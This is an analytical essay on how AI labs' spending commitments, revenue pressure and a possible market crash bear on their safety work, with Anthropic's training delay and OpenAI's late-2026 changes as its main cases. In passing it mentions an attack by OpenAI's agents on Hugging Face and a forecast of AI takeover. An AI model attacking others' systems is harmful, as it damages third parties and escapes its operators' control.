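The history of the 100-day claim is a reason to check who would have to pay if a popular number turned out to be wrong, and who has the data to correct it. AI already has confusing growth rates, such as the 80-fold figure for Anthropic that a headline misreported. Outsiders can now correct that kind of mistake because Anthropic has to publish its revenue every quarter. They have no equivalent figures for how quickly AI is speeding up research inside the labs, which matters more than revenue to forecasts of AGI.

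## How do spending commitments bear on safety decisions now?

An AI lab that cuts back on safety work in a hurry to pay its bills could hurt many people besides its investors, whereas a railway that couldn't cover its costs hurt mainly the people who had invested in it. Safety work here means the research, testing, security and release decisions that are supposed to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm.

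Take-or-pay contracts give a lab a reason to hurry. The lab owes the same amount whether its next model is on sale or still in testing, so each extra week of testing delays the new model's sales without reducing the bills. A forecast of early success makes waiting look even worse. If AI will soon do most AI research, the first lab to reach that point might pull far ahead of the others, so pausing to run more tests can look like letting a competitor win.

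The same forecast can also be a reason to slow down. If AI triples the speed of research, a lab that pauses for six weeks misses what used to be 18 weeks of progress. But if it doesn't pause, its safety staff have only six weeks to understand changes that used to take 18 weeks to happen. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano is more worried about safety staff having too little time. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he predicted AI might take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until security and alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend) were much better. Whether a forecast of rapid progress leads to more or less safety work depends largely on what the forecaster expects rivals to do in the meantime.

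### What a six-week delay costs

Anthropic has to pay $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, or about $194 million a day. A six-week delay could therefore waste at most $8.1 billion in compute bills, and only if every computer stood idle, including those serving paying customers.

In November, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks that affected only the pretraining of its next model. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. The table assumes that 80% of Anthropic's compute goes to research, as in the first half of 2026. The one-quarter share in the third row is only an illustration.

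| What happens during the six weeks | Compute wasted |
|---|---|
| All computers stand idle | $8.1 billion |
| Customers get their usual service, but all research computers stand idle | $6.5 billion |
| Only a quarter of the research computers stand idle | $1.6 billion |
| Every research computer gets other useful work | Close to zero |

Even these figures are probably too high for late 2026, because much of the capacity Anthropic will pay for over the year has yet to arrive. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), the company's compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, six weeks would cost about $4.5 billion.

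A delay could even save Anthropic money by reducing its need for expensive short-term compute. If $1.6 billion of pretraining compute could replace short-term compute that costs 50% more, Anthropic would save $2.4 billion. But it would have to find short-term contracts that it could end or avoid signing. Leaving the SpaceX deal, for example, takes 90 days' notice, about twice as long as the delay.

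The larger cost is probably lost sales from the delay. If the next model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 20%, or about $13.6 billion a year, releasing it six weeks late would lose about $1.6 billion in sales. The loss would grow if customers moved to a rival in those weeks and stayed. A company would lose these sales even without long contracts, but the contracts prevent it from cutting its costs to match.

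### Anthropic's pause policy and training delay

In 2023, Anthropic promised in its first Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026, it dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that such a commitment no longer made sense with AI advancing so fast and competitors racing ahead. Anthropic also argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while careless ones continued.

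Anthropic cited competition as its reason for the change, but the change also freed it from a promise that could have become very expensive. Anthropic made the change in the same month as a $30 billion funding round, though it was raising money for much of the year.

In its S-1, Anthropic said it might delay a release, restrict access to a model or withhold it from general use, depending on how it assesses the risks. Sharma (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that the company makes these decisions case by case. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company, but would slow development only if the rest of the industry did too.

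Before its shares began trading, Anthropic voluntarily delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month so that it could better protect the model's weights from theft. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief could use them to run it. Anthropic disclosed the delay in its prospectus, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). It also warned in the prospectus that safety measures might slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth.

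On November 30, Amodei announced what was probably the same delay, of at least six weeks from November to January. Its main purpose was to improve security and alignment, and no incident had prompted it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic was prepared to extend the delay.

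The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this modelling probably underestimates the effect slightly. The estimate is so small because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods for six weeks and then start pretraining with better ones. Amodei's description could still be fair if he meant the next model's release date, which might slip by the full six weeks.

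Anthropic loses little from the delay, and progress slows only a little, because its computers and researchers can do other useful work. To slow progress much more, Anthropic would have to leave chips idle or limit them to safety research and serving customers. A short delay can still be worthwhile if it stops someone from stealing the model.

Anthropic also announced that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei proposed that the law require all leading labs to wait 60 to 90 days. The estimates below assume that labs keep observing the wait as AI speeds up AI research.

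| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | | | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | |

The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used the AI Futures Project's model, so its results don't independently confirm Lifland's. Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei had spoken of the benefits of gaining "an extra year or two". If each day of waiting continued to gain 2.1 days, as in their 60-day case, labs would have to wait about 174 days to gain one year. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the AI race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h.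 In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he likened Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85 km/h.

Others doubted that the pretraining delay was real. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Anthropic also now has public shareholders who could sue over a false statement. Neither safeguard would help much if the delay was real but happened to suit Anthropic's schedule.

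Anthropic's shares rose by about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). This doesn't show that investors liked the delay, because they could already have read about a delay in the prospectus. The price was also already volatile, having opened 34% above the $83 offer price on November 19 and fallen below $83 the following week.

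### Calls for everyone to slow down

In July 2026, AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,386 of them have now signed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately control the pace of automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

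Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down on September 12. By that night, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, as did Microsoft's Satya Nadella. *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had argued against slowing down two days earlier. Nvidia sells chips, so Huang's position is easy to explain financially. Microsoft also earns money from AI computing, but its minimum-spend contract with Anthropic would protect some of that revenue in a slowdown.

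OpenAI published its own proposal on November 30. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing they have adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

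Kaplan objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. He expected a limit based on perplexity to push labs towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Long compute contracts would make that shift more likely, because a lab that has already paid for its chips will look for a way to use them, and the easiest way may be one the limit doesn't cover.

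On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the promise Anthropic had dropped in February, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so they probably didn't agree on what Anthropic should have done.

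Calls for a joint slowdown could be good for AI labs' business. If labs all cut back on research, they could sell more compute to customers, and new rules might keep newcomers out. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

This reading fits some parts of the plan better than others. Large labs can afford mandatory audits more easily than start-ups can. But the waiting period would apply to models that significantly advance the frontier, so it would restrict the leaders most and give others time to catch up.

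In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) replied to the broader charge that Anthropic puts business first. He wrote that it had "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points for the sake of its mission. He also defended what he calls its "Race to the Top" strategy, in which Anthropic adopts a safe practice, recruits say they chose the company because of it, and other labs copy it to compete for staff. Being ahead can give Anthropic more influence on other labs, though Amodei acknowledged that it also speeds up the field.

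He added in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz (2026) uses this admission against him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that racing for first place is harder to justify on safety grounds if a lab in second place can still raise standards. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when doing so puts it at some disadvantage. Without knowing how much more influence the leader has, outsiders can't tell whether first place is worth the extra speed.

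### Is the pressure financial or competitive?

A lab under only competitive pressure would refuse to wait, even with unlimited money, because a rival might overtake it, while a lab under only financial pressure would refuse because of its bills, even if every rival stopped too.

Anthropic's two unilateral steps help a little to distinguish financial pressure from fear of rivals. Anthropic can still sell the new model during the 14-day wait, so it loses little immediate revenue but gives up some of its research lead. It chose 14 days for itself but proposed 60 to 90 for everyone. Fear of rivals is the more likely reason for that difference, since bills don't explain it well. Lotz reports that Anthropic has also paused model launches. Long launch pauses would test financial pressure better, because they hold back products that could be earning money.

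Large spending commitments make competition more dangerous for a company. If a rival took a fifth of Anthropic's customers, Anthropic would lose about $13.6 billion a year at its third-quarter rate. If it could return a fifth of its compute, it would save about $14 billion of its $70.7 billion bill, roughly offsetting the loss. But under its long contracts, it would still owe almost the whole bill. Its managers might honestly say they were worried about the rival, even if those contracts were what made the rival so threatening.

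Internal records could show which pressure mattered more in a particular decision.

| Record | Sign of financial pressure | Sign of competitive pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Notes from the meeting that approved a launch | Managers discuss the quarter's revenue or a payment to a supplier | Managers discuss a rival's launch date |
| Dates when managers overruled safety staff | Mostly near the end of a quarter or a funding round | Mostly just after a rival's launch |
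| Compute set aside for safety research | Falls after the company misses a revenue target | Falls after a rival's model scores better |
| Response to a joint slowdown | Managers still resist delays | Managers accept longer delays |

The last row would be the most useful, because a joint slowdown would remove much of the competition, but companies would still have to pay their bills. Researchers would also need records of launches that managers delayed. If they looked only at cases where managers overruled safety staff, they would overestimate how often money or competition decided the outcome.

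### Can governance protect a decision to wait?

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI and the interests of people the company affects. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, generally elects a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, according to the cover of Anthropic's S-1. Public shareholders therefore couldn't replace the board if a safety delay caused Anthropic to miss a revenue target.

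However, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, so it is not an independent check on the founders. Mowshowitz thinks it looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. Most employees have much of their wealth in Anthropic shares, so they could lose money from a long delay. But many joined because they feared AI, and it is hard to predict how employees would vote.

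Outside shareholders who wanted the trust to be stricter would have trouble enforcing its terms. Sharma explains that they would have to hold at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year before suing and throughout the case. In a company valued at about $1.5 trillion when it went public, that could mean owning shares worth around $100 billion.

Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment and the resulting plans are adequate. The board and the trust must also approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals create much of the risk anyway. This requirement is a useful check on using competition as an excuse, but it does less about financial pressure, because a manager worried about quarterly revenue is unlikely to cite that in a risk report.

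Before boards approve a launch, Sharma wants them to ask the finance chief what a 90-day delay would cost. For Anthropic, 90 days of bills come to about $17.4 billion, or 12% of the cash, short-term investments and credit it had at the end of September, excluding the money from its share sale. It could afford such a delay in 2026, especially since most of its compute would stay in use. OpenAI is losing far more money and would find a delay harder to afford.

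Voting control does not protect Anthropic from its suppliers, who can demand payment whatever the founders and trustees decide. It also does not oblige anyone to buy more shares or lend more money. Investors paid more than the planned price range despite the pretraining delay disclosed in the prospectus, but that delay was short and Anthropic had plenty of cash. A year-long delay in 2029, with much larger bills and perhaps less cash, would be a harder test of its governance.

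## What would happen to safety work if expectations collapsed?

Anthropic delayed a training run in 2026, when investors were eager to fund it. A lab would find such caution harder after a crash, but how much harder would depend on what had gone wrong. "The AI bubble bursting" may mean that share prices fall while AI keeps improving, that the labs' revenue disappoints, or that AI stops improving.

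Share prices have fallen during rapid AI progress before. Nvidia's shares lost about half their value in 2022, the year OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released ChatGPT. In *Bubble Politics*, Anton Leicht argues that prices could fall sharply even if AI succeeds, because investors have bet on incompatible futures. For example, if a few countries run AI for the world, the data centres that other governments want for themselves will lose money. Once it becomes clear which future is coming, people who bet on the others will sell, and nervous investors may follow.

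Leicht expects AI progress to survive such a crash, partly because companies have already committed most of the money for the next few years' compute. But much of that money has to come from the labs' future customers and investors, so the commitments are less reassuring than they sound.

The table gives the most plausible effects of each event on safety work. They are inferences, because no leading lab has yet gone through any of these events in full.

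| | Share prices fall but AI keeps improving | Revenue disappoints | AI stops improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | Their shares lose value, so some leave | Managers look for savings | Labs hire fewer people, and some researchers change field |
| Compute for safety research | Little change at first | Plentiful if demand is weak, scarce if the lab sells every spare hour | Plentiful, since larger models bring little benefit |
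| Security | Little change at first | Budgets shrink, and a bankrupt lab may have to sell its models | Rivals catch up, so stolen models are worth less |
| Release standards | Some pressure to impress investors | Strong pressure to release early | Fewer new dangers to test for |
| Political attention | Falls, although the danger hasn't | Moves to lost savings and jobs | Falls, partly for good reason |

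Safety work would suffer most if money ran short while AI kept improving, because the risks would keep growing while fewer people worked on them. If AI stopped improving, safety teams would also lose money, but they would have more time to address the risks. A long fall in share prices would also make it harder to raise money for compute, which could slow AI progress a few years later.

Long computing contracts make staff more vulnerable to layoffs, because a lab can dismiss people faster than it can leave a take-or-pay contract. Compute and infrastructure made up about 71% of Anthropic's operating costs in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic couldn't reduce that bill, it would have to cut everything else by 35% to lower its total costs by 10%, though it could give up some short-term compute first. The researchers who kept their jobs might have more compute than before, since the lab would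 be paying for idle chips anyway.

### OpenAI in late 2026

OpenAI is a partial example of disappointing revenue. Its annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about 20% below its internal plan, which suggests a plan of about $62 billion. The gap is roughly four times its ChatGPT advertising business, which 박 (2026), in *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아*, puts at $3 billion a year. The $50 billion is itself partly an estimate, because OpenAI adds projected customer usage to its subscription income, as Landymore explains.

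By early November, OpenAI had raised less than half of the $30 billion it originally wanted, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion instead of the $1.4 trillion it had hoped for, and had put off its share listing to 2027 at the earliest (Tangermann, 2026, *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall*). OpenAI announced the delay in the summer, so this autumn's stall in revenue can't have caused it. In December, the company was still struggling to raise $20 billion (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*).

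The rest of the industry has not collapsed with it. Anthropic's shares were trading 45% above their offer price when the news came out. Nvidia's shares fell 8%, and CoreWeave's, which rents out computing power for AI, fell 12%. But a Senate hearing about Nvidia's chief executive had also unsettled investors.

OpenAI doesn't have to make emergency cuts either. Forlini reports that it has about $130 billion on its balance sheet and expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year. At that rate, the money would last almost three years. It would last a little over two years if OpenAI lost about $58 billion a year, the rate it projected in July for 2027 to 2030.

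In a December 3 memo obtained by Bloomberg, Greg Brockman told OpenAI's staff that "time-discounted revenue" was now the company's north star (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*). He asked them to consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it and to plan six months ahead instead of two years. He was wary of measures such as weekly users, which "require a second step to turn into revenue".

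Time-discounting means a dollar counts for less the later it arrives. Brockman's rate isn't public, but at 30% a year, $100 million earned six months from now would count as $88 million today, and the same amount earned two years from now would count as $59 million. Safety research does badly by this measure. A test that keeps a dangerous model off the market brings in nothing, and alignment research may take years to earn anything, if it ever does. Safety teams that had to follow the rule would probably move towards work that customers pay for, such as making AI agents reliable, and away from research on catastrophic risks.

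Brockman may not have meant the rule to cover safety teams. He made an exception for long-term bets such as drug development, and said OpenAI would keep investing in its most advanced reasoning models.

OpenAI had already reorganised its safety work before revenue stalled. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left in July as the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and had called this streamlining before its listing. OpenAI denies disbanding the team, and nobody appears to have lost a job. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) finds that the accounts agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle subjects such as biological and cyber risk.

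In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information, but one of them, Mikita Balesni, believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Neither side described the firings as a way to save money. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak up and work with outside experts as they used to. If they are right, the company's safety work could suffer even if its budget stays the same.

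OpenAI's revenue had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters, so a shortage of revenue is a poor explanation for the summer's changes. A better explanation, at least for the preparedness team, is that OpenAI wanted to look orderly before a share sale. None of these accounts gives OpenAI's safety budget before or after the changes, so we can't tell from them whether it has cut spending on safety. It is also too soon to see what effect the memo will have.

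### What companies and governments cut in earlier downturns

The 2022 slump in technology shares is the closest precedent for how a collapse in expectations could affect safety staff. Microsoft announced 10,000 job cuts in January 2023, nearly 5% of its workforce. By March it had eliminated its ethics and society team, according to the newsletter Platformer. The team had about 30 members in 2020, but a reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to about seven.

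But Microsoft had money to spend. It announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in the same month as the layoffs, and it kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets rules for the whole company. A manager had told the team that senior executives wanted to get OpenAI's models to customers very quickly. The downturn gave Microsoft an occasion to close the team, but this hurry was probably at least as important.

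When demand collapsed in the telecom bust, Lucent, which owned Bell Labs, cut research and development from about $3.5 billion in 2001 to about $1.5 billion in 2003. Its revenue fell just as fast, from about $21 billion to $8.5 billion, so the share it spent on research hardly changed. But these totals don't show which kinds of research survived. By 2008, its successor, Alcatel-Lucent, was abandoning basic physics to concentrate on work closer to its products. Research on how a future AI might deceive its developers is also far from a product, so it may be vulnerable to the same kind of cut.

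Governments have cut AI research when it failed to meet expectations. In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that the field's results had been disappointing, and Britain ended most of its support outside a few universities. In the United States, the market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, and the military research agency DARPA soon cut its AI programmes. These periods, known as "AI winters", provide little evidence about safety teams, which didn't exist then, but they do show that funders can cut support for a whole field when its boldest promises aren't met.

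A few patient funders can keep unfashionable research going. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began funding Geoffrey Hinton's programme on neural networks in 2004, when most AI researchers had little interest in them. Neural networks now underlie every leading AI model.

### How safety philanthropy depends on AI shares

Charities that work on AI safety have already lost a large funder. The FTX Future Fund, which relied on the fortune of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, had committed about $160 million to AI safety and other causes by September 2022. Its staff resigned two months later, when his exchange, FTX, collapsed and they could no longer be sure the fund would pay its grants. Some charities also had to worry about money they had already received. Effective Ventures later agreed to return about $27 million to the bankrupt company, and the Alignment Research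 Center gave back $1.25 million.

Other donors also had less money that year. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, cut its planned giving to the charity evaluator GiveWell from $500 million to $350 million after share prices fell. But ChatGPT soon made AI a popular subject, and in April 2023 the British government committed £100 million to the project that became its AI Security Institute. Safety researchers couldn't expect funding to recover so quickly if AI itself fell short of expectations.

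Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, still funds much of the safety work outside the labs. One grantee, Redwood Research, has a $36 million grant and helped investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, assuming that both Anthropic and OpenAI go public.

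Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake into a nonprofit last year so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The pledge is worth about $162 billion at a price 45% higher, but it would be worth about $34 billion if the shares fell 70% below the offer price. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, so a crash before then would reduce their donations too.

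Even $34 billion is several times the roughly $8 billion that Coefficient has directed to all its causes since 2014. The greater danger is therefore that charities hire people based on money they haven't received, rather than that donations vanish.

Much of the money may go to other causes anyway. Coefficient has promised a malaria charity some of the future proceeds from its AI and biosecurity investments, according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Anthropic is also setting up a fund with 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, and says the fund could, for example, help workers affected by AI. It keeps its safety research in-house because that work has commercial value as well as public benefit.

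Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the board can add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion, a 50% rise could increase the fund from $75 billion to about $158 billion, while a 50% fall would reduce it to $37.5 billion. These swings would make the fund an especially unreliable source of money for charities that depended on it.

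Safety donors have one good reason to keep AI shares. If AI advances quickly, the shares should rise just as safety work becomes more urgent, and if AI stops improving, donors lose money when the money is less needed. But this hedge fails if share prices fall while AI keeps improving. Owning the shares also creates a conflict of interest, because a donor may lose money when a charity criticizes a lab persuasively.

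Some of these charities have become more careful since FTX. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal-welfare charity, told Pollard that effective altruists (members of a movement to do the most good per dollar, and an important source of safety funding) have learned not to rely too much on one funder. Having several funders gives less protection if they all own shares in the same few companies.

### Would a collapse give safety researchers more time?

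*We're not prepared for an AI market crash* presents a crash as an opportunity. It argues that labs would be short of money and distracted, journalists would turn against them, and an angry public would support restrictions that the labs could no longer block.

A crash could also slow AI down. A dangerous capability that needs 100 times today's compute is about 4.2 years away if compute triples every year, but about 6.6 years away if it only doubles. The delay would give a team of 100 safety researchers 664 person-years of work instead of 419. But if the crash also made their lab cut the team by more than 37%, they would get less safety work done than if there had been no crash.

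This is a rough calculation. Extra years near the end may be worth more, because researchers could study models closer to the dangerous one. But labs could cut safety staff within weeks, while growth wouldn't slow immediately because they have already ordered compute for the next year or two.

Cheap compute would help both careful and careless people. If the rent for an Nvidia H100 fell from $2 an hour to $0.70, a university with $10 million could buy about 14 million hours instead of 5 million, and so could a start-up with no safety team.

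The industry would probably become more concentrated, since companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft could afford to buy a failed lab's chips and hire its staff. With fewer labs, competition might be less intense and regulators would have fewer companies to watch. But employees who disliked a lab's safety record would have fewer places to go, and a careful company would have fewer chances to show that a different approach works.

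Someone would also buy the failed lab's models. US bankruptcy law allows a court to bring in a privacy ombudsman when a company sells its customers' data, as happened when the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025. The law has no similar provision for an AI model that could help people carry out cyberattacks. Guarding the weights costs money, and an administrator trying to repay creditors may want to spend as little as possible on it.

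If expectations collapsed, a government might rescue a large lab. After OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke in November 2025 of a possible federal "backstop" for AI financing, David Sacks replied that there would be no bailout, because other companies would take a failed lab's place. But it is easier to rule out a bailout during a boom than during a collapse. A rescue would let the government insist on safety tests, but it would also give the government an interest in the lab's revenue. When the US government took about 10% of Intel in August 2025, it removed some of the conditions on the company's earlier grants.

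Crashes can lead to new laws. Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act days after WorldCom's bankruptcy, but the law dealt with accounting and auditors because voters were angry about fraud. After an AI crash, politicians would have similar reasons to protect savers and electricity customers, but less reason to worry about future models, which many voters would by then think were never coming.

### Missed dates and false alarms

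Leicht fears that a crash would discredit people who have warned about powerful AI, even if they were right about the danger. Policymakers remember what advocates tell them, and policies to prevent catastrophes depend on the belief that AI will progress quickly. A crash would also help populists dismiss everything experts say about AI. This is a political judgement, but research on false alarms can partly test it.

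About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed more people in areas with more false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the local false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

In *Crying Wolf* (1998), Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied people on the Carolina coast who had received evacuation orders for two hurricanes in one summer. They found a much smaller effect, with unnecessary evacuations doing little to change what people did next time. A hurricane stays in the news for days, so residents could see why officials had been worried, whereas people have only minutes to decide whether to trust a tornado warning.

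AI warnings are more like the hurricane in this respect, because the public can see that AI is improving and sometimes causes harm. The attack on Hugging Face happened, whether or not AGI arrives by 2028. But people in a storm's path know that hurricanes exist, while many people doubt that AI could ever threaten humanity and may stop listening after fewer mistakes. Unlike weather officials, Anthropic and OpenAI also sell what they make forecasts about. They have given many of the earliest dates, and listeners may not distinguish between a company's sales talk and a safety researcher's warning.

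A forecaster who correctly gives a 20% chance of disaster next year will look wrong four times out of five, because no disaster will happen. In November 2026, Christiano said that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months. If it has not done so by November 2027, people will probably call his warning a false alarm, even though he said only that it might happen.

Stating forecasts as probabilities may help. In an experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked people to decide each night whether to treat a town's roads against ice. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference to how often people followed the advice. Telling them the probability of freezing led them to follow it more often and make better decisions. However, they received quick feedback on many forecasts, which a politician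 deciding on AI policy will not get.

Forecasters can make the damage worse by refusing to admit a mistake. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* compares two ways of doing this: moving the date back every year, as Musk has with self-driving Teslas, and reinterpreting events until the forecast seems right. Someone whose date for dangerous AI has passed could always claim that safety measures prevented the danger. That may sometimes be true, but it won't persuade anyone unless the forecaster said beforehand what evidence would show it.

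### Preparing for a downturn

Labs could set aside money for safety work while they still have it, but a promise to do so isn't enough, even in a boom. In July 2023, OpenAI said it would give 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. Fortune reported the following May that the team, which had since broken up, had never received anything close to that amount.

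American coal mining shows what happens to such promises in a downturn. Regulators accepted guarantees from financially healthy mining companies that they would restore the land, and required no collateral. When coal prices fell, three of the largest companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with more than $2 billion of these guarantees outstanding. Owners of US nuclear reactors, by contrast, generally have to build up separate funds for dismantling the reactors.

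A lab could fund its safety work in advance by paying three years of costs into an independent trust. For a team of 300 people who cost $1 million a year each, that would be $900 million, or 2% of the cash OpenAI expects to use up this year. The trust would have to hold cash or government bonds instead of the lab's own shares. It would also need a contract for compute and a right of access to the lab's models, because safety researchers can do little without them. Charities could similarly sell donated AI shares promptly and keep a year or two of costs in reserve.

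Leicht advises advocates whose arguments have relied on very fast progress to stay quiet for a while after a crash, because explaining what they really meant would remind everyone of what they had said. This might protect a few reputations, but it would leave policy to other people when labs could be cutting safety staff. Leicht's suggestion that policy should depend less on product launches is more useful, since some of the largest risks come from models that labs use only internally.

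Advocates could also tie their warnings to what AI can do instead of to a year. "A lab should not release a model that can break into a hardened company network until it has tested safeguards" is good advice whether such a model arrives in 2027 or 2040. But it is easy to put off acting on a warning without a date. Politicians need some idea of timing to decide how much to spend now, so advocates would still have to give odds for a range of dates.

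A collapse could also weaken legal safety duties. California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, applies its main duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. OpenAI could lose nine-tenths of its revenue and still be far above that threshold. But a new company that bought a bankrupt lab's models might have had no revenue the year before, so it could run the same models without those duties. The European Union's AI Act instead presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a set amount of compute, regardless of the developer's revenue.
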